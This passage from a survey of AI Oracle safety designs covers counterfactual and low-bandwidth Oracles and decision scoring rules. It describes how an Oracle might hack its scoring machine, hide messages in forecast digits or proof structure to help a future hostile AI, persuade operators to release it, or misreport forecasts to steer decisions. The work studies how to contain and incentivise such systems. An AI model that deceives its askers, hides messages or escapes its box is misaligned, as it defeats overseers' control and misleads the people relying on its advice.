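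Several things make this method more practical. When people read an answer, the episode ends immediately, so the operators can start the next one without waiting for the outcome. If each episode contained 100 questions, ten erasures would give 1,000 scored answers. The Oracle would learn less from these than from 1,000 answers in separate weeks, though, because share prices in any one week tend to move together. The developers could also train the Oracle on historical questions first and use erasures mainly to keep it up to date.

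Some questions are hard to score. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. If the answer is erased, somebody who hasn't seen it must still test the treatment, or the automatic system cannot score the answer. A hospital that tests only the treatments its Oracle recommends would stop testing when an answer was erased, and the Oracle would never learn from its mistakes. The asker must also accept the loss of an erased answer and not put the question to a second Oracle.

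*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes an Oracle that needs no real erasures. It uses a learned model of the real world to construct a fictional one, in which people see a blank screen whatever the Oracle answers. It works out which answer would best predict events in the fictional world, then displays that answer on a real screen. Since no answer reaches anyone in the fictional world, none can score well by influencing people.

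The asker never loses an answer, but the Oracle has to predict how people behave when the screen is blank, which it has never observed. Holtman notes that random erasures solve this problem because they are a form of exploration, in which a learner tries something to find out what happens. As a substitute, he suggests using records of times when people received an answer to some other question, which told them nothing about the current one. For example, someone who has just read a rainfall forecast knows about as little about next week's share prices as someone looking at a blank screen.

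That substitute should work when the questions are unrelated. It would work badly for an Oracle that forecasts the same share's price every week, since last week's forecast may still be affecting the price. And if nobody ever blanks the real screen, engineers can't directly check the Oracle's forecasts for the blank-screen world against real outcomes, so an error in the model could last a long time. Holtman's design also needs a world model that engineers can edit separately from the part of the system that chooses answers, and today's language models don't come with one.

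Another variant drops the reward. In *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, Armstrong (2019) concluded that the design could use a simple sequence predictor instead of a utility function, a possibility raised by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. The predictor can continue a record of past answers and observations on the assumption that the next answer will be erased, without comparing answers by the reward they would earn. The design then includes no search for high-scoring answers, although a network trained to predict might still learn to search internally.

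### An accurate answer about another world

Heitzig objects that the counterfactual answer assumes nobody reads it, and anyone reading it knows that this assumption is false. If the outcome depends on what the asker believes, the answer is therefore about the wrong situation.

An Oracle rewarded only for unread answers predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, which is the useful prediction when people want a warning. Suppose an Oracle forecasts that a storm will kill 200 people, the authorities evacuate the coast, and five people die. The forecast was off by 195 deaths, but it did what a forecast should do. Holtman makes the same point about questions on future risks, where people want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true. An Oracle scored on what happened after the warning would have lost reward for giving it.

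Advice is different because the person who reads a prediction may act on it and change the outcome. Suppose a patient asks how likely she is to be alive in five years. Without an answer, she would not see a specialist, and her chance would be 40%, so the oracle answers 40%. That figure frightens her into treatment, which raises her chance to 70%. The 40% was useful as a warning, but if she also uses it to decide how much to save for retirement, she will save too little.

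The size of the error depends on how people react to the forecast. In the start-up example, the chance of success without a forecast is 60%, and announcing 60% doesn't change it, so the counterfactual answer is right. In the election example, publishing the no-forecast figure of 80% lowers the favourite's chance to 69%, so the counterfactual Oracle is off by 11 percentage points. An Oracle that optimised its published forecast for accuracy would be off by about 8 points.

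Heitzig is therefore right that a counterfactual Oracle can be the less accurate of the two, but this objection is more about usefulness than safety. A counterfactual Oracle can't choose between self-fulfilling prophecies, and an asker who understands its answer can treat it as a baseline and consider separately how people will react to it. People who read the answer in a newspaper headline probably won't do that.

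The world in which an answer goes unread can also be strange, because people there know that they asked a question and lost the answer. If fund managers depend on a weekly forecast, they may sell in a panic when it doesn't arrive, and the Oracle's forecasts will then describe that panic. A commenter on *Oracle paper* suggested making the Oracle assume that all its future answers would be erased as well, so that the asker could safely repeat the question. Armstrong replied that n erasures in a row have a probability of only εⁿ, which is one in a million for three erasures at a rate of 1%. By then the asker would probably be very frustrated, and the Oracle would base every answer on this unlikely world. He thought it better to make erasures rarer than to let people ask again.

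### Surprise tests

The design is close to ordinary machine learning. Wei Dai (2019) explained in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* that an erasure means the developers have selected the episode for training. The Oracle learns by supervised training, which compares its output with a correct answer that the Oracle had no part in producing. It keeps learning while in use, so it can adjust as the world changes.

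Random selection distinguishes the scheme from training on a fixed set of old questions. Christiano had described the same idea in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. Developers normally train a system, then deploy it on questions that may look different. He proposed instead choosing the training cases at random from the live ones, after the system has answered. If the system can't predict the choice, its training cases can't differ noticeably from the rest, so good behaviour in training should carry over to ordinary use.

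Unlike historical data, a surprise erasure can distinguish an Oracle that reports its best estimate from one that chooses answers for their effects. Suppose a bank has a 30% chance of failing if nobody publishes a forecast, and that forecasts of 30% and 80% would each come true if published. An Oracle that picks whichever of the two would score better when published answers 80%. If the device erases that answer, the chance of failure stays at 30%, and the expected squared error is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.5² = 0.46, compared with 0.21 for an answer of 30%. Training would therefore push the Oracle away from 80%.

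The test detects only influence that makes answers less accurate. If the Oracle may attach an explanation to its forecast and the automatic system scores only the number, the content of the explanation does not affect the score. The design therefore gives the Oracle no reason to fill the explanation with propaganda, or to make it true or helpful. Operators who want reliable explanations would need a way to score those automatically too, and the persuasion experiments suggest that human ratings would be a poor substitute.

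The start of training is also risky, because the Oracle is mostly guessing and most of its answers would go to readers. Operators can avoid this risk by hiding every answer until the forecasts are good, and the chance of producing a dangerous text at random seems tiny anyway. Wei Dai worries more about a capable Oracle that behaves badly while adjusting to an unfamiliar situation.

### Can the Oracle attack its judge?

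Armstrong and O'Rourke's argument requires an automatic system that nobody can manipulate. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, questioned this assumption in the comments on Wei Dai's post. The system is a physical machine that receives the Oracle's output. Turner argued that designers who plan to make this machine very hard to hack face the same problem as people who try to confine a hostile AI, because they are still running an AI that is looking for ways to hurt them.

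Wei Dai first answered that the machine could be extremely simple. It could store the answer in memory, wait for the correct figure and subtract one from the other. Such a machine offers far less to attack than a human reader does. Christiano added that gradient descent wouldn't push the Oracle towards hacking the machine. He saw the danger as a problem of inner alignment, which is whether a trained system ends up pursuing the goal its developers trained it on.

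Wei Dai then distinguished an Oracle that tries to make its answer close to the correct figure from one that tries to make the machine record a low error. Both would get the same training scores as long as no hacking took place. He realised that even the first kind might get out of its box and change the correct figure to match its answer. The designers need an Oracle that tries to be accurate while behaving as if it had no influence on the truth, even when it does. He called this a rather unnatural kind of agent and said that the problem was harder than he had thought.

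A similar disagreement arose over limiting the Oracle's reward to one episode. In the comments on *Oracle paper*, a reader imagined an Oracle that answered every question with the same persuasive text. The reader argued that since most answers reach the asker, somebody would soon read the text and let the Oracle out. Armstrong replied that an Oracle would do this only if it cared about what happened after its episode, because the episode ends before the asker reads the text. The reader objected that this assumed the AI would behave well. Armstrong answered that designers specify the reward and can make it episodic, in training as well as in theory.

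Whether a trained Oracle would respect that limit depends on the training method. Ofer, a commenter on Wei Dai's post, described a procedure that gives a system new random parameters whenever it fails an episode and keeps its parameters whenever it succeeds. After enough episodes, the system that remains is likely to be one that keeps succeeding, perhaps because it arranges easy future episodes for itself. Ofer later accepted that gradient descent doesn't work like this, and Christiano said that most commonly used algorithms are known to optimise reward within an episode, at least roughly. But Evan Hubinger, also an alignment researcher, thought it quite plausible that systems with longer-term goals are simpler, in which case ordinary training might produce them anyway.

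Nobody in these exchanges ran an experiment, and the disagreement is about what kinds of systems training tends to produce. The counterfactual reward removes a motive that plain accuracy scoring would supply, but not one that the Oracle acquired in some other way. An Oracle that wanted to be free for its own reasons could write a dangerous text in every episode, and people would read it in 99% of them. It couldn't tell in advance which 1% would go unread and be scored, but that wouldn't matter if it cared little about its score.

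### A reward from somebody else

The automatic system also gets the correct figure from the outside world, and somebody other than the Oracle could tamper with it. Wei Dai calls one version of this "reward takeover". An Oracle may foresee that a hostile AI or an unfriendly government will take control of its reward, and give an answer that benefits that future controller.

Suppose an Oracle forecasts a share price a month ahead and typically misses by £2, so its expected squared error is 4. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that a hostile AI will take over the world within the month, even if nobody reads the forecast. That AI could find the stored forecast and set the official price to match it, reducing the error to zero. It might do so only if the forecast contained a hidden message that would have led people to build the AI sooner if they had read it.

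This offer would reduce the Oracle's squared error by an average of 0.01 × 4 = 0.04. Hiding the message in the digits after the pence moves the forecast by at most half a penny, which adds at most 0.000025 to the squared error, so the Oracle would include the message. Making erasures rarer doesn't help, because it reduces the benefit and the added error by the same proportion. In the other 99% of episodes, people read the forecast and the message has its intended effect.

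The hostile AI gains nothing in the world where it pays, because nobody there read the message. To have a reason to pay, it would have to think that being the kind of AI that pays makes the Oracle more likely to help its counterpart in the world where people did read it. Decision theorists disagree about whether paying is rational in a similar puzzle called counterfactual mugging. In that puzzle, a person who has lost a coin toss must decide whether to pay a predictor that would have given them a larger sum if they had won, but only if they were someone who pays after losing. The Oracle only has to predict that the payment will come, which takes no unusual reasoning.

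A single Oracle can't create a hostile AI from nothing in this way, because the AI must already have some chance of arising in the unread world. The Oracle's message can only make that AI more likely or bring it forward. Designers can reduce the danger by having the automatic system reject unneeded digits. Forecasts over shorter periods also help, since an AI would have to take control and reward the Oracle within minutes instead of months. Designers can also shut the Oracle down without reward at the first sign of a takeover, so that the hostile AI would have to seize the shutdown mechanism before it could reward the Oracle.

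The scenario is speculative and assumes an Oracle that can predict how an AI that doesn't exist yet would bargain. Still, the incentive grows with the chance of a takeover during the episode, so the design protects people less as that risk rises.

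## How much does a short list of permitted answers help?

A counterfactual Oracle can write any text, and its safety depends on how the operators reward it. With a low-bandwidth Oracle, the asker lists answers that all seem harmless, and the Oracle can only pick one of them. The asker reads that answer and acts on it, and the Oracle's reward depends on what happens before the episode ends.

*Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong, 2017) calls this an on-policy Oracle because its answers are about the world in which people do read them. The operators don't erase any answers, so the asker never loses one and the Oracle can learn from every episode. But the answer can again change the outcome that decides the reward.

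### The reward defines the question

In the earlier stock-picking example, the reward fell in equal steps from 1 for naming the best company to 0 for naming the worst. For a list L of any length |L|, naming the company that finishes in position r earns

R = (|L| − r)/(|L| − 1)

With 11 companies, naming the one that finishes third earns (11 − 3)/10 = 0.8.

An asker who cares mainly about finding the winner could set the reward to 1/r instead, which might change the answer. Suppose one company is certain to finish third, while another is equally likely to finish first or last. The first formula gives 0.8 for naming the steady company and an average of 0.5 for naming the risky one, whereas 1/r gives 0.33 for the steady company and an average of 0.55 for the risky one.

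Armstrong points out that the asker may not need to state a formula, because a skilled Oracle could work out what the asker will reward. People could then ask for things they would recognise only on seeing them. But the Oracle would be choosing whatever will impress the asker, and the persuasion experiments showed that bad advice can impress people.

### Counting the bits

A list of 2^k answers lets the Oracle send k bits of information, because it takes k yes-or-no choices to single out one item.

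| What the Oracle may answer | Number of possible answers | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| One of 11 companies | 11 | 3.5 |
| One of 1,000 research projects | 1,000 | 10 |
| One of a million research projects | 1,000,000 | 20 |
| Any 200 words from a vocabulary of 1,000 | 10^600 | 1,993 |

Armstrong explains why a small number of bits might be safe by treating the problem as one about codes. Alice puts questions to the Oracle, and Eve overhears every answer. The Oracle gets the highest possible reward if Eve learns a secret key, which stands for the argument that would persuade Alice to release the Oracle. If the key has six binary digits, there are 64 possible keys. A list of 32 answers could narrow these down to two at best, so Eve would still have to guess. Armstrong therefore allows fewer than 32 answers.

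Nobody knows how long the real key is. It could be very short if the Oracle's box is easy to hack, or extremely long if the Oracle must persuade a large group of sceptics who each have a veto. A cautious asker will therefore choose a much shorter list than would be ideal.

The count also grows with every question, since m answers of k bits each carry km bits. Suppose an engineer designs a machine in 50 steps, and at each step the Oracle picks one of 16 ordinary components. Each answer carries only 4 bits, but the 50 answers together carry 200 bits and select one machine out of 2^200. An Oracle that cared about later episodes could guide the engineer towards a dangerous machine even if no single component it picked was dangerous.

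An episodic Oracle has no reason to lay this groundwork if the asker scores each answer before asking the next question. The engineer would have to test each component when installing it. Armstrong concludes that the design works best for problems that people can break into small questions, checking each answer in turn. Splitting one answer between two Oracles doesn't avoid the limit if the asker needs both halves before scoring either.

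### When naming an option makes it win

The list limits what the Oracle can say, but the Oracle may still gain by choosing an answer for its effects. To avoid this, Armstrong says the question should be "top-answer-preserving". Each option's expected reward is calculated twice, first supposing that the Oracle gives no answer and then supposing that it names that option. The question passes if the same option ranks highest both times.

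For example, suppose that without any announcement one company's shares would rise by 12% and another's by 5%, and that being named adds 2 percentage points. The first company's shares rise more whichever company is named, by 14% against 5% if it is the first and by 12% against 7% if it is the second. The question therefore passes, even though the answer has some influence on share prices.

Now suppose that, if the Oracle said nothing, a large company's shares would rise by about 4% and a small one's by 3%. Being named adds 5 points for the large company but 20 for the small one, because its shares are easier to move. Either company would probably win if the Oracle named it, but the small one would win by 19 points and the large one by only 6. Share prices are uncertain, so the small company is the safer choice for the Oracle, and the question fails to identify the company that would probably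 have won without the Oracle's influence.

Armstrong simulated an extreme version of this. A small neural network had to pick the most profitable of 14 companies drawn at random from 26, whose expected profits fell by one per letter from 23 for A to −2 for Z. In one version, naming A, C, E or any other alternate letter raised that company's profit by 10, and naming any other company lowered its profit by 10. If A to I were all on the list, naming A, C, E, G or I would on average make that company the most profitable, since even company I's profit would rise from 15 to 25, above A's 23. If B was the best company on the list, naming it would cut its profit to 12. An Oracle could therefore be right almost every time while telling the asker little about which company was best before it answered.

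A short list limits where the Oracle can steer, but it doesn't remove the choice among self-fulfilling answers that Heitzig warns about.

Careful scoring can help with some questions. Suppose a funder has a list of 1,000 research projects and asks an Oracle which is most likely to succeed. If the funder supports only the recommended project, there is nothing to compare it with. Armstrong suggests also funding a project chosen at random from the list, and rewarding the Oracle if its choice does better. Since both projects are funded, funding alone doesn't give the recommended one an advantage. The judgment of which project did better can be entirely subjective.

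This reward works better for avoiding bad projects than for finding the best one. If results perfectly reflected quality, the best project on the list would always beat a random rival, but the 50th best would beat 950 of the other 999, so naming it would still earn the reward 95% of the time. The judges may also favour the recommended project because they know the Oracle chose it.

### A contest for good questions

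In *Contest*, Armstrong (2019) tried to find out how much people could do with these restrictions by offering $350 for the best question for a low-bandwidth Oracle, $350 for the best question for a counterfactual one, and $300 for interesting ideas that didn't quite work. After seeing some early entries, he also asked entrants to say how long each episode would last and how the operators would calculate the reward by the end of it.

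*Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (2020) split the low-bandwidth prize between two entrants. William_S suggested using an Oracle to criticise a plan for building a safe AI. People would first list possible problems and lines of thought, and the Oracle would pick one. They would then spend a fixed time thinking about both that one and another picked at random, and reward the Oracle if its choice proved more useful. The Oracle can't write a misleading criticism, because people write all the criticisms. However, it can only pick from the list, so it won't help with a flaw that nobody has thought of. Another entrant conceded that their own, similar proposal would reward apparent insight, which may differ from actual insight.

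Wei Dai's winning entry was to ask the Oracle where to find evidence of the most serious crime in progress or being planned. The Oracle would answer with map coordinates and a place to look, such as a basement or a browser history. Investigators would search there, search more intrusively if they found enough evidence, and reward the Oracle according to how serious the crime was. Wei Dai noted that this could be used to run a minimally intrusive police state.

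The list in that entry is very long. If the coordinates pick out ten-metre squares, the Earth's land surface has about 1.5 trillion of them. With 16 places to look in each square, an answer carries about 44 bits. Nobody could consider every option, so the asker has to trust that searching is harmless in general.

Other entries in *Contest* also permitted more answers than they seemed to. One asked which neighbourhoods to evacuate before a natural disaster and allowed any combination. With 100 neighbourhoods there are 2^100 combinations, so the answer carries 100 bits. Another had the Oracle rank a million possible experiments. A program would pick three at random for people to carry out and experts to judge, and only afterwards reveal the names of the Oracle's top ten. This stops the experts from favouring the Oracle's choices, but ten names from a million carry about 178 bits even in random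 order.

Finding bugs suits the design better. In one entry, the Oracle names a location in a program and a type of bug, experts look for it, and the reward depends on how serious the bug is. Naming a line of code doesn't put a bug there, and a wrong answer wastes only the experts' time. If the program has a million lines and the list has four types of bug, each answer carries about 22 bits of information.

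An entry about earthquakes needs only one bit. The Oracle says whether an earthquake of a given size will strike a given area by a certain date. "No" earns nothing. "Yes" earns 1/p − 1 if the earthquake happens and −1 if it doesn't, where p is a threshold that the asker chooses. If the true probability is q, the expected reward for "yes" is

q(1/p − 1) − (1 − q) = q/p − 1

This is positive only when q is greater than p. So if p is set to 0.2, the Oracle says "yes" whenever the chance is above 20%, which could be the level at which a city would want to prepare.

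Many entries failed because they lacked a list of answers or a way to score them. One person asked which direction for AI safety work was best, and Armstrong replied that a low-bandwidth Oracle needs a list of options. Another proposed a short list of explanations for why humanity has seen no aliens, but didn't say what evidence would show which was right by the end of an episode. In a reminder shortly before the deadline, Armstrong said that some entrants had clearly misunderstood.

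### Can a proof carry a hidden message?

One entrant in *Contest* wanted Oracles to prove mathematical theorems, with a computer program checking the proofs. The entrant assumed that a correct proof in a formal language could not contain a hidden message. Armstrong replied that he could easily hide a message in a correct proof by adding unnecessary steps. People would struggle to tell which steps the proof needed, especially if the Oracle had also rewritten the main argument.

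An Oracle could hide a message in a proof even without adding extra steps. If the proof has ten lemmas (small results used along the way) that can go in any order, there are 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders, so the order alone can carry almost 22 bits.

The commenter Gurkenglas suggested accepting only the shortest proof of the theorem. The Oracle would also have to prove to the checking program that no shorter one existed, and nobody would read that second proof. Another commenter suggested putting proofs in a fixed order and requiring the first acceptable one. With both rules, each theorem has exactly one permitted proof. The Oracle could then choose only whether to answer, which is a one-bit choice, even if the proof is a thousand pages long.

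The number of bits therefore depends on how many answers the rules allow, not on how long the answer is. But showing that a proof is the shortest may be far harder than finding it, because the Oracle has to rule out every shorter one. A single permitted answer can also be harmful. For example, a proof that a certain kind of program exists may include the program, which could be dangerous to run.

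### Who checks the list?

The asker has to guarantee that the list is harmless, since the Oracle has no reason to. At one minute per answer, a person could check 1,000 answers in about 17 hours, but a million would take roughly eight years of full-time work.

A shorter list can be safer even if nobody can recognise a harmful option. Suppose one in every million possible projects would be disastrous. If people draw 1,000 projects at random for the Oracle to choose from, the chance that the list includes a disastrous one is 0.1%. If they draw a million, the chance is 63%. Gurkenglas proposed a version of this for sets too large to list. The Oracle would have to answer at random from some part of the set, and prove to a checking program that this part was no smaller than, say, a thousandth of the whole. A harmful answer would then be at most a thousand times as likely as if the Oracle had drawn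 at random from the whole set.

But whether an answer is harmful often depends on facts the asker doesn't know. One entry had the Oracle choose the best course of action from a list written by people, who would carry it out and later score the results. A commenter on *Contest* pointed out that the Oracle might choose a harmful option if a hostile AI was about to arise and could reward the Oracle after taking over. Suppose one option would stop that AI and earn the Oracle a score of 0.8 from the judges. Another leaves a 50% chance of a takeover, and would earn the Oracle 1 if the takeover happens and 0.7 if it doesn't. The riskier option has an expected score of 0.85, so the Oracle recommends it. Both options might look harmless to the people who wrote the list.

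Even a one-bit answer can give an Oracle too much influence when the decision is important enough. One entrant wanted to ask whether to release an AI that its developers already believed to be safe. A commenter objected that there was no obvious way to reward a correct answer, and warned, "Don't let it control you with a single bit." Another entrant proposed asking the Oracle how few bits it would need to do serious harm, so that people could set a limit. Nobody could safely score that answer either, because checking it would mean letting the Oracle do the harm.

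The restriction makes an Oracle only slightly less useful when people already have many reasonable options and can't tell which is best, as with a funder's applications or a million lines of code, but much less useful when they need an idea that nobody has had. An Oracle that picks from existing drug candidates may save years of testing, but it can't describe a new drug unless the list includes every molecule it might propose. Somebody then has to decide which of those molecules are safe to make.

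## Can an Oracle advise on a decision without steering it?

People often consult an Oracle because they have to choose between several actions. The Oracle could pick one from a list, but the asker may also want to know what each action would lead to. A conditional prediction is a forecast of what would happen if the asker took a given action. Boeken and colleagues give the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which forecasts global temperatures for each of several air pollution scenarios.

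Conditional predictions also seem to stop answers from changing the outcomes they predict. In the Covid example, a public forecast of an outbreak turns out to be false because the government responds with social distancing. If the Oracle instead forecasts what will happen with distancing and what will happen without it, the government's response won't make either forecast wrong.

### When fixing the action is enough

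Boeken and colleagues work out exactly when this reasoning holds. The forecast may affect the outcome only through the action, and no hidden factor may influence both the action and the outcome. The probability of the outcome after a given action is then the same whatever the Oracle reports, so only one conditional forecast is correct and the Oracle cannot choose among self-fulfilling answers. Boeken and colleagues also prove that if a causal diagram breaks either condition, some situation that fits the diagram has no correct forecast.

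Their epidemic example meets the condition once the Oracle makes conditional predictions. The Oracle reports a 100% chance of an outbreak without distancing and a 0% chance with it. The government compares the two and orders distancing, and no outbreak follows.

Many real decisions don't meet the condition. Suppose a central bank asks an Oracle what inflation would be at each possible interest rate, then publishes the forecasts. Shops may use them to set prices, so the forecasts influence inflation even after the bank has fixed the rate. A hidden factor causes a different error. If surgeons operate mainly on patients who look strong, and the Oracle sees only the written records, its forecast may be accurate for the patients who usually have surgery but far too hopeful for a frail one.

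The asker also has to describe the actions in enough detail. Hudson gives the example of a professor who asks about lunch at several restaurants without saying what they would order at each. A forecast that they won't enjoy one restaurant may come true because it leads them to order something cheap there.

### A lie that nobody checks

Even when only one conditional forecast is correct, the Oracle may have an incentive to give an incorrect one. It has no such incentive in the epidemic example, because both results are certain. The problem arises when some actions have more predictable results than others. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed this in 2010 with a two-action example.

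To make their example concrete, suppose a city wants a bridge finished on time. An experienced builder has a 50% chance of managing this, and a cheap builder has 25%. The city asks an Oracle for both chances and hires the builder with the higher one. The city then rewards the Oracle by the logarithmic rule, but only for its forecast about the hired builder.

| Oracle's forecast for the experienced builder | Builder hired | True chance of finishing on time | Oracle's expected log score | Expected squared error |
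|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (honest) | Experienced | 50% | −0.693 | 0.25 |
| 20% (false) | Cheap | 25% | −0.562 | 0.19 |

If the Oracle answers honestly, its expected score is 0.5 × ln 0.5 + 0.5 × ln 0.5 = −0.693. If it understates the experienced builder's chance, the city hires the cheap builder, and the expected score rises to 0.25 × ln 0.25 + 0.75 × ln 0.75 = −0.562. The Oracle therefore halves the city's chance of getting its bridge on time, because the outcome is easier to predict when that chance is 25% than when it is 50%.

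An auditor would find nothing wrong, because the 25% chance the Oracle gave the cheap builder was correct and nobody will ever find out how the experienced builder would have done.

Othman and Sandholm proved that a better scoring rule can't solve this problem if there is only one predictor, the asker always takes the action that looks best according to its forecasts, and the rule is symmetric, meaning that it doesn't favour any outcome over another. No such rule can guarantee both that the asker takes the best action and that the Oracle gets its highest expected score by forecasting that action's results honestly. With two outcomes, a symmetric proper rule gives the same expected score for an honest forecast of 25% as for one of 75%, and the lowest for 50%, so it can't make the Oracle prefer the experienced builder.

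The Oracle may have an even stronger reason to recommend a bad action when there are more possible outcomes. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* compares a good action whose possible outcomes are all equally likely with a bad action whose outcome is certain. With ten possible outcomes, the paper's version of the squared-error rule gives an honest forecast an average score of 0.1 for the good action and 1 for the bad one.

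The known solutions each drop one of Othman and Sandholm's assumptions.

### Choosing at random

In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, which run a separate prediction market for each action and cancel all of them except the one for the action taken. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) analyses a version in which forecasters take turns, and each earns the amount by which their forecast outscores the previous one.

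Their example is a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The current market forecast gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a two-fifths chance. The last forecaster agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only one third. If the forecaster reports this honestly, the company invests in wind, and the forecaster earns nothing because they haven't improved the wind forecast. If they report the same chance for solar but claim that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar, and the forecaster earns an expected 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast. The forecaster therefore has an incentive to steer the company to the worse investment.

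Chen and colleagues prove that forecasters in such a market have a strict incentive to be honest about every action only if there is some chance that the asker will take each one. They consider two forecasters who disagree only about an action that the asker will certainly not take. Both forecasters expect the same payment from any given report, so the same report is best for both, but it can't be honest for both.

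Their remedy is to choose at random and divide the score by the probability of the chosen action. Suppose the city hires the builder with the better forecast 99% of the time and the other builder 1% of the time. If the Oracle falsely gives the experienced builder a 20% chance, the city will usually hire the other builder and that forecast will go untested. But 1% of the time the city will hire the experienced builder anyway, and the Oracle's score will be multiplied by 100. The Oracle's overall expected score is the sum of its ordinary expected scores for the two builders, which is −1.255 if it is honest and −1.479 if it lies, so lying now lowers its expected score by 0.223.

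Chen and colleagues compare the asker to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If students know which questions the assistant is likely to mark, they will neglect the others. If the assistant might mark any question, and gives more weight to the questions it is less likely to mark, each student's expected grade is the same as if the assistant had marked everything.

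The asker doesn't need to fix the probabilities in advance. Forecasters only need to believe that every action is possible and that the scoring will account for each action's probability. The asker can also make the best action's probability as close to 1 as they like. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) builds on this method for groups of learning agents.

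Randomising does the city little harm, since hiring the worse builder 1% of the time lowers the average chance that the bridge is finished on time by only a quarter of a percentage point. But the asker must be willing to take the worst action sometimes, and no hospital would give one patient in a thousand a drug that it expects to be fatal. Hudson adds that people may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose, and the scoring depends on those probabilities. Small probabilities also make training slow. If the asker takes an action once in 10,000 decisions, collecting 100 results for it takes about a million decisions.

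### Paying the Oracle in shares

Oesterheld and Conitzer still let the asker take the best action every time, but they give up symmetry. In the simplest version of their method, a firm gives its adviser some of its shares. The adviser then gains when the firm does well, so it recommends whatever is best for the firm.

The firm may also want to know how well the recommended action is likely to turn out. It can learn this by selling shares at a rising price. One of their formulas pays

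m × y − m²/2

where m is the value that the adviser forecasts for the recommended action and y is the value that the firm actually gets. In effect, the adviser buys m shares for a total of m²/2. The first sliver of a share is almost free and each further sliver costs more, so the adviser stops buying when the price reaches what it thinks a share is worth.

In the bridge example, suppose finishing on time is worth 1 to the city and finishing late is worth 0. An Oracle that recommends the experienced builder and reports a value of 0.5 has an expected reward of 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.125. Its highest possible expected reward for recommending the cheap builder is 0.25 × 0.25 − 0.031 = 0.031.

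Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a reward scheme that always favours the best recommendation can strictly reward honesty only about the expected value of the recommended action's results. For example, it can't give the Oracle a reason to reveal whether a plan is certain to earn £1 million or has an even chance of earning £2 million or nothing. Any extra reward for predicting such details would give the Oracle an incentive to recommend actions whose details are easy to predict.

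Boeken and colleagues found a partial solution. If the asker knows that the expected values of any two actions differ by more than some amount Δ, they can add an accuracy bonus that never exceeds Δ. The bonus is then too small to make a worse action worth recommending, but it still gives the Oracle a reason to forecast the details honestly. However, the asker has to know Δ before hearing any forecasts, and the bonus has to be tiny when the decision is close, which is when advice about the details might matter most.

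The main drawback of paying in shares is that the asker must put a number on how good every outcome is. They could avoid writing a formula in advance by rating the result afterwards, but the Oracle would then choose advice for its effect on that rating. Hudson points out that the method can fail when outcomes change what the asker wants or their ability to report honestly. For example, if the city pays the Oracle according to an inspector's report, the Oracle has a reason to recommend a builder who is good at fooling inspectors.

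### Two Oracles in competition

Hudson drops the assumption that there is only one predictor. In zero-sum joint scoring, two or more Oracles make forecasts about every action, and the asker pays each one its own accuracy score minus the average score of the others:

Payment to Oracle i = s(i) − average of s(j) over the other Oracles j

Here s is an ordinary symmetric, strictly proper scoring rule, such as the logarithmic one, and the asker applies it only to forecasts about the action taken. The rewards always add up to zero.

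The asker also needs a rule for combining the forecasts. In Hudson's main version, they are optimistic, which means that for each action they believe whichever Oracle gives the more favourable forecast, and then take the action that looks best. In the bridge example, suppose both Oracles know the true chances and one of them always reports honestly. The other has these options:

| Other Oracle's strategy | Builder hired | Its log score | Honest rival's log score | Payment |
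|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report both chances honestly | Experienced | −0.693 | −0.693 | 0 |
| Give the experienced builder 20% | Experienced | −0.916 | −0.693 | −0.223 |
| Give the cheap builder 60% | Cheap | −0.815 | −0.562 | −0.253 |

The lie that worked for a single Oracle no longer changes the city's choice, because the honest rival still gives the experienced builder a 50% chance. The lie lowers the liar's score by 0.223. Overstating the cheap builder's chance does change the choice, but then the liar's forecast for the hired builder is worse than the rival's. The cheap builder's predictability doesn't help the liar, because it raises the rival's score too.

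If both Oracles give the experienced builder a 20% chance, the city hires the cheap builder and each Oracle scores zero. But either could score 0.223 by reporting 50%, because the city would then hire the experienced builder and the rival's false forecast would be scored. The shared false forecast is therefore unstable, at least if the Oracles can't collude.

Hudson's general proof follows the same steps. In any equilibrium (a set of reports that no Oracle could improve on by changing only its own), every Oracle expects a payment of zero. If an inflated forecast made the asker choose an action, another Oracle could earn more than zero by reporting honestly on that action without changing the choice. If an Oracle understated the results of the best action, another could earn more than zero by reporting honestly on it and getting the asker to choose it. Neither case can be an equilibrium, so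 in every equilibrium the asker takes the best action and all the Oracles forecast its results honestly.

The guarantee is weaker for actions that the asker rejects. An Oracle gains nothing by lying about them, but it may not lose anything either. With the log score, both Oracles could give the cheap builder any chance from about 8% to just under 50%, and neither could gain by changing its report. If one reported 5%, its rival could claim just over 50% so that the city hired the cheap builder. The rival would then score more than zero, because the 5% forecast was even less accurate than its own.

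An asker who doesn't want to rely only on the most favourable forecast could average the forecasts instead. With two Oracles, this gives the same guarantee under a standard assumption about the asker's preferences. With three or more, one honest Oracle may not be able to raise the average enough to correct a lie shared by the others, so the proof also requires that groups of Oracles can change their reports together. Alternatively, the asker can occasionally leave a random Oracle out of the average.

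Hudson also describes a rule under which each Oracle does strictly best by being honest about every action. If the Oracles disagree about any actions, the asker takes one of those; otherwise, the asker takes the best action. The rule is impractical because even slight forecasting errors would make the Oracles disagree about every action, leaving the asker to choose at random.

Modest randomness is more useful. Chen and colleagues require every action to be possible, but an asker with two or more competing Oracles can limit the randomness to actions they would be willing to take if they knew the truth. Under some further conditions on how the asker chooses, the Oracles then have a strict incentive to be honest about all those actions, and the asker never has to risk a disastrous one. This would help developers train a system on forecasts of the outcomes of its possible actions, including actions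 they never let it try.

Hudson proves that any symmetric scoring rule with the main guarantee must be zero-sum. Rewarding several Oracles for accuracy, or running them side by side, is therefore not enough, and developers are unlikely to create the right incentive by accident. Payment in shares doesn't contradict this result, because it isn't symmetric.

### Searching many actions

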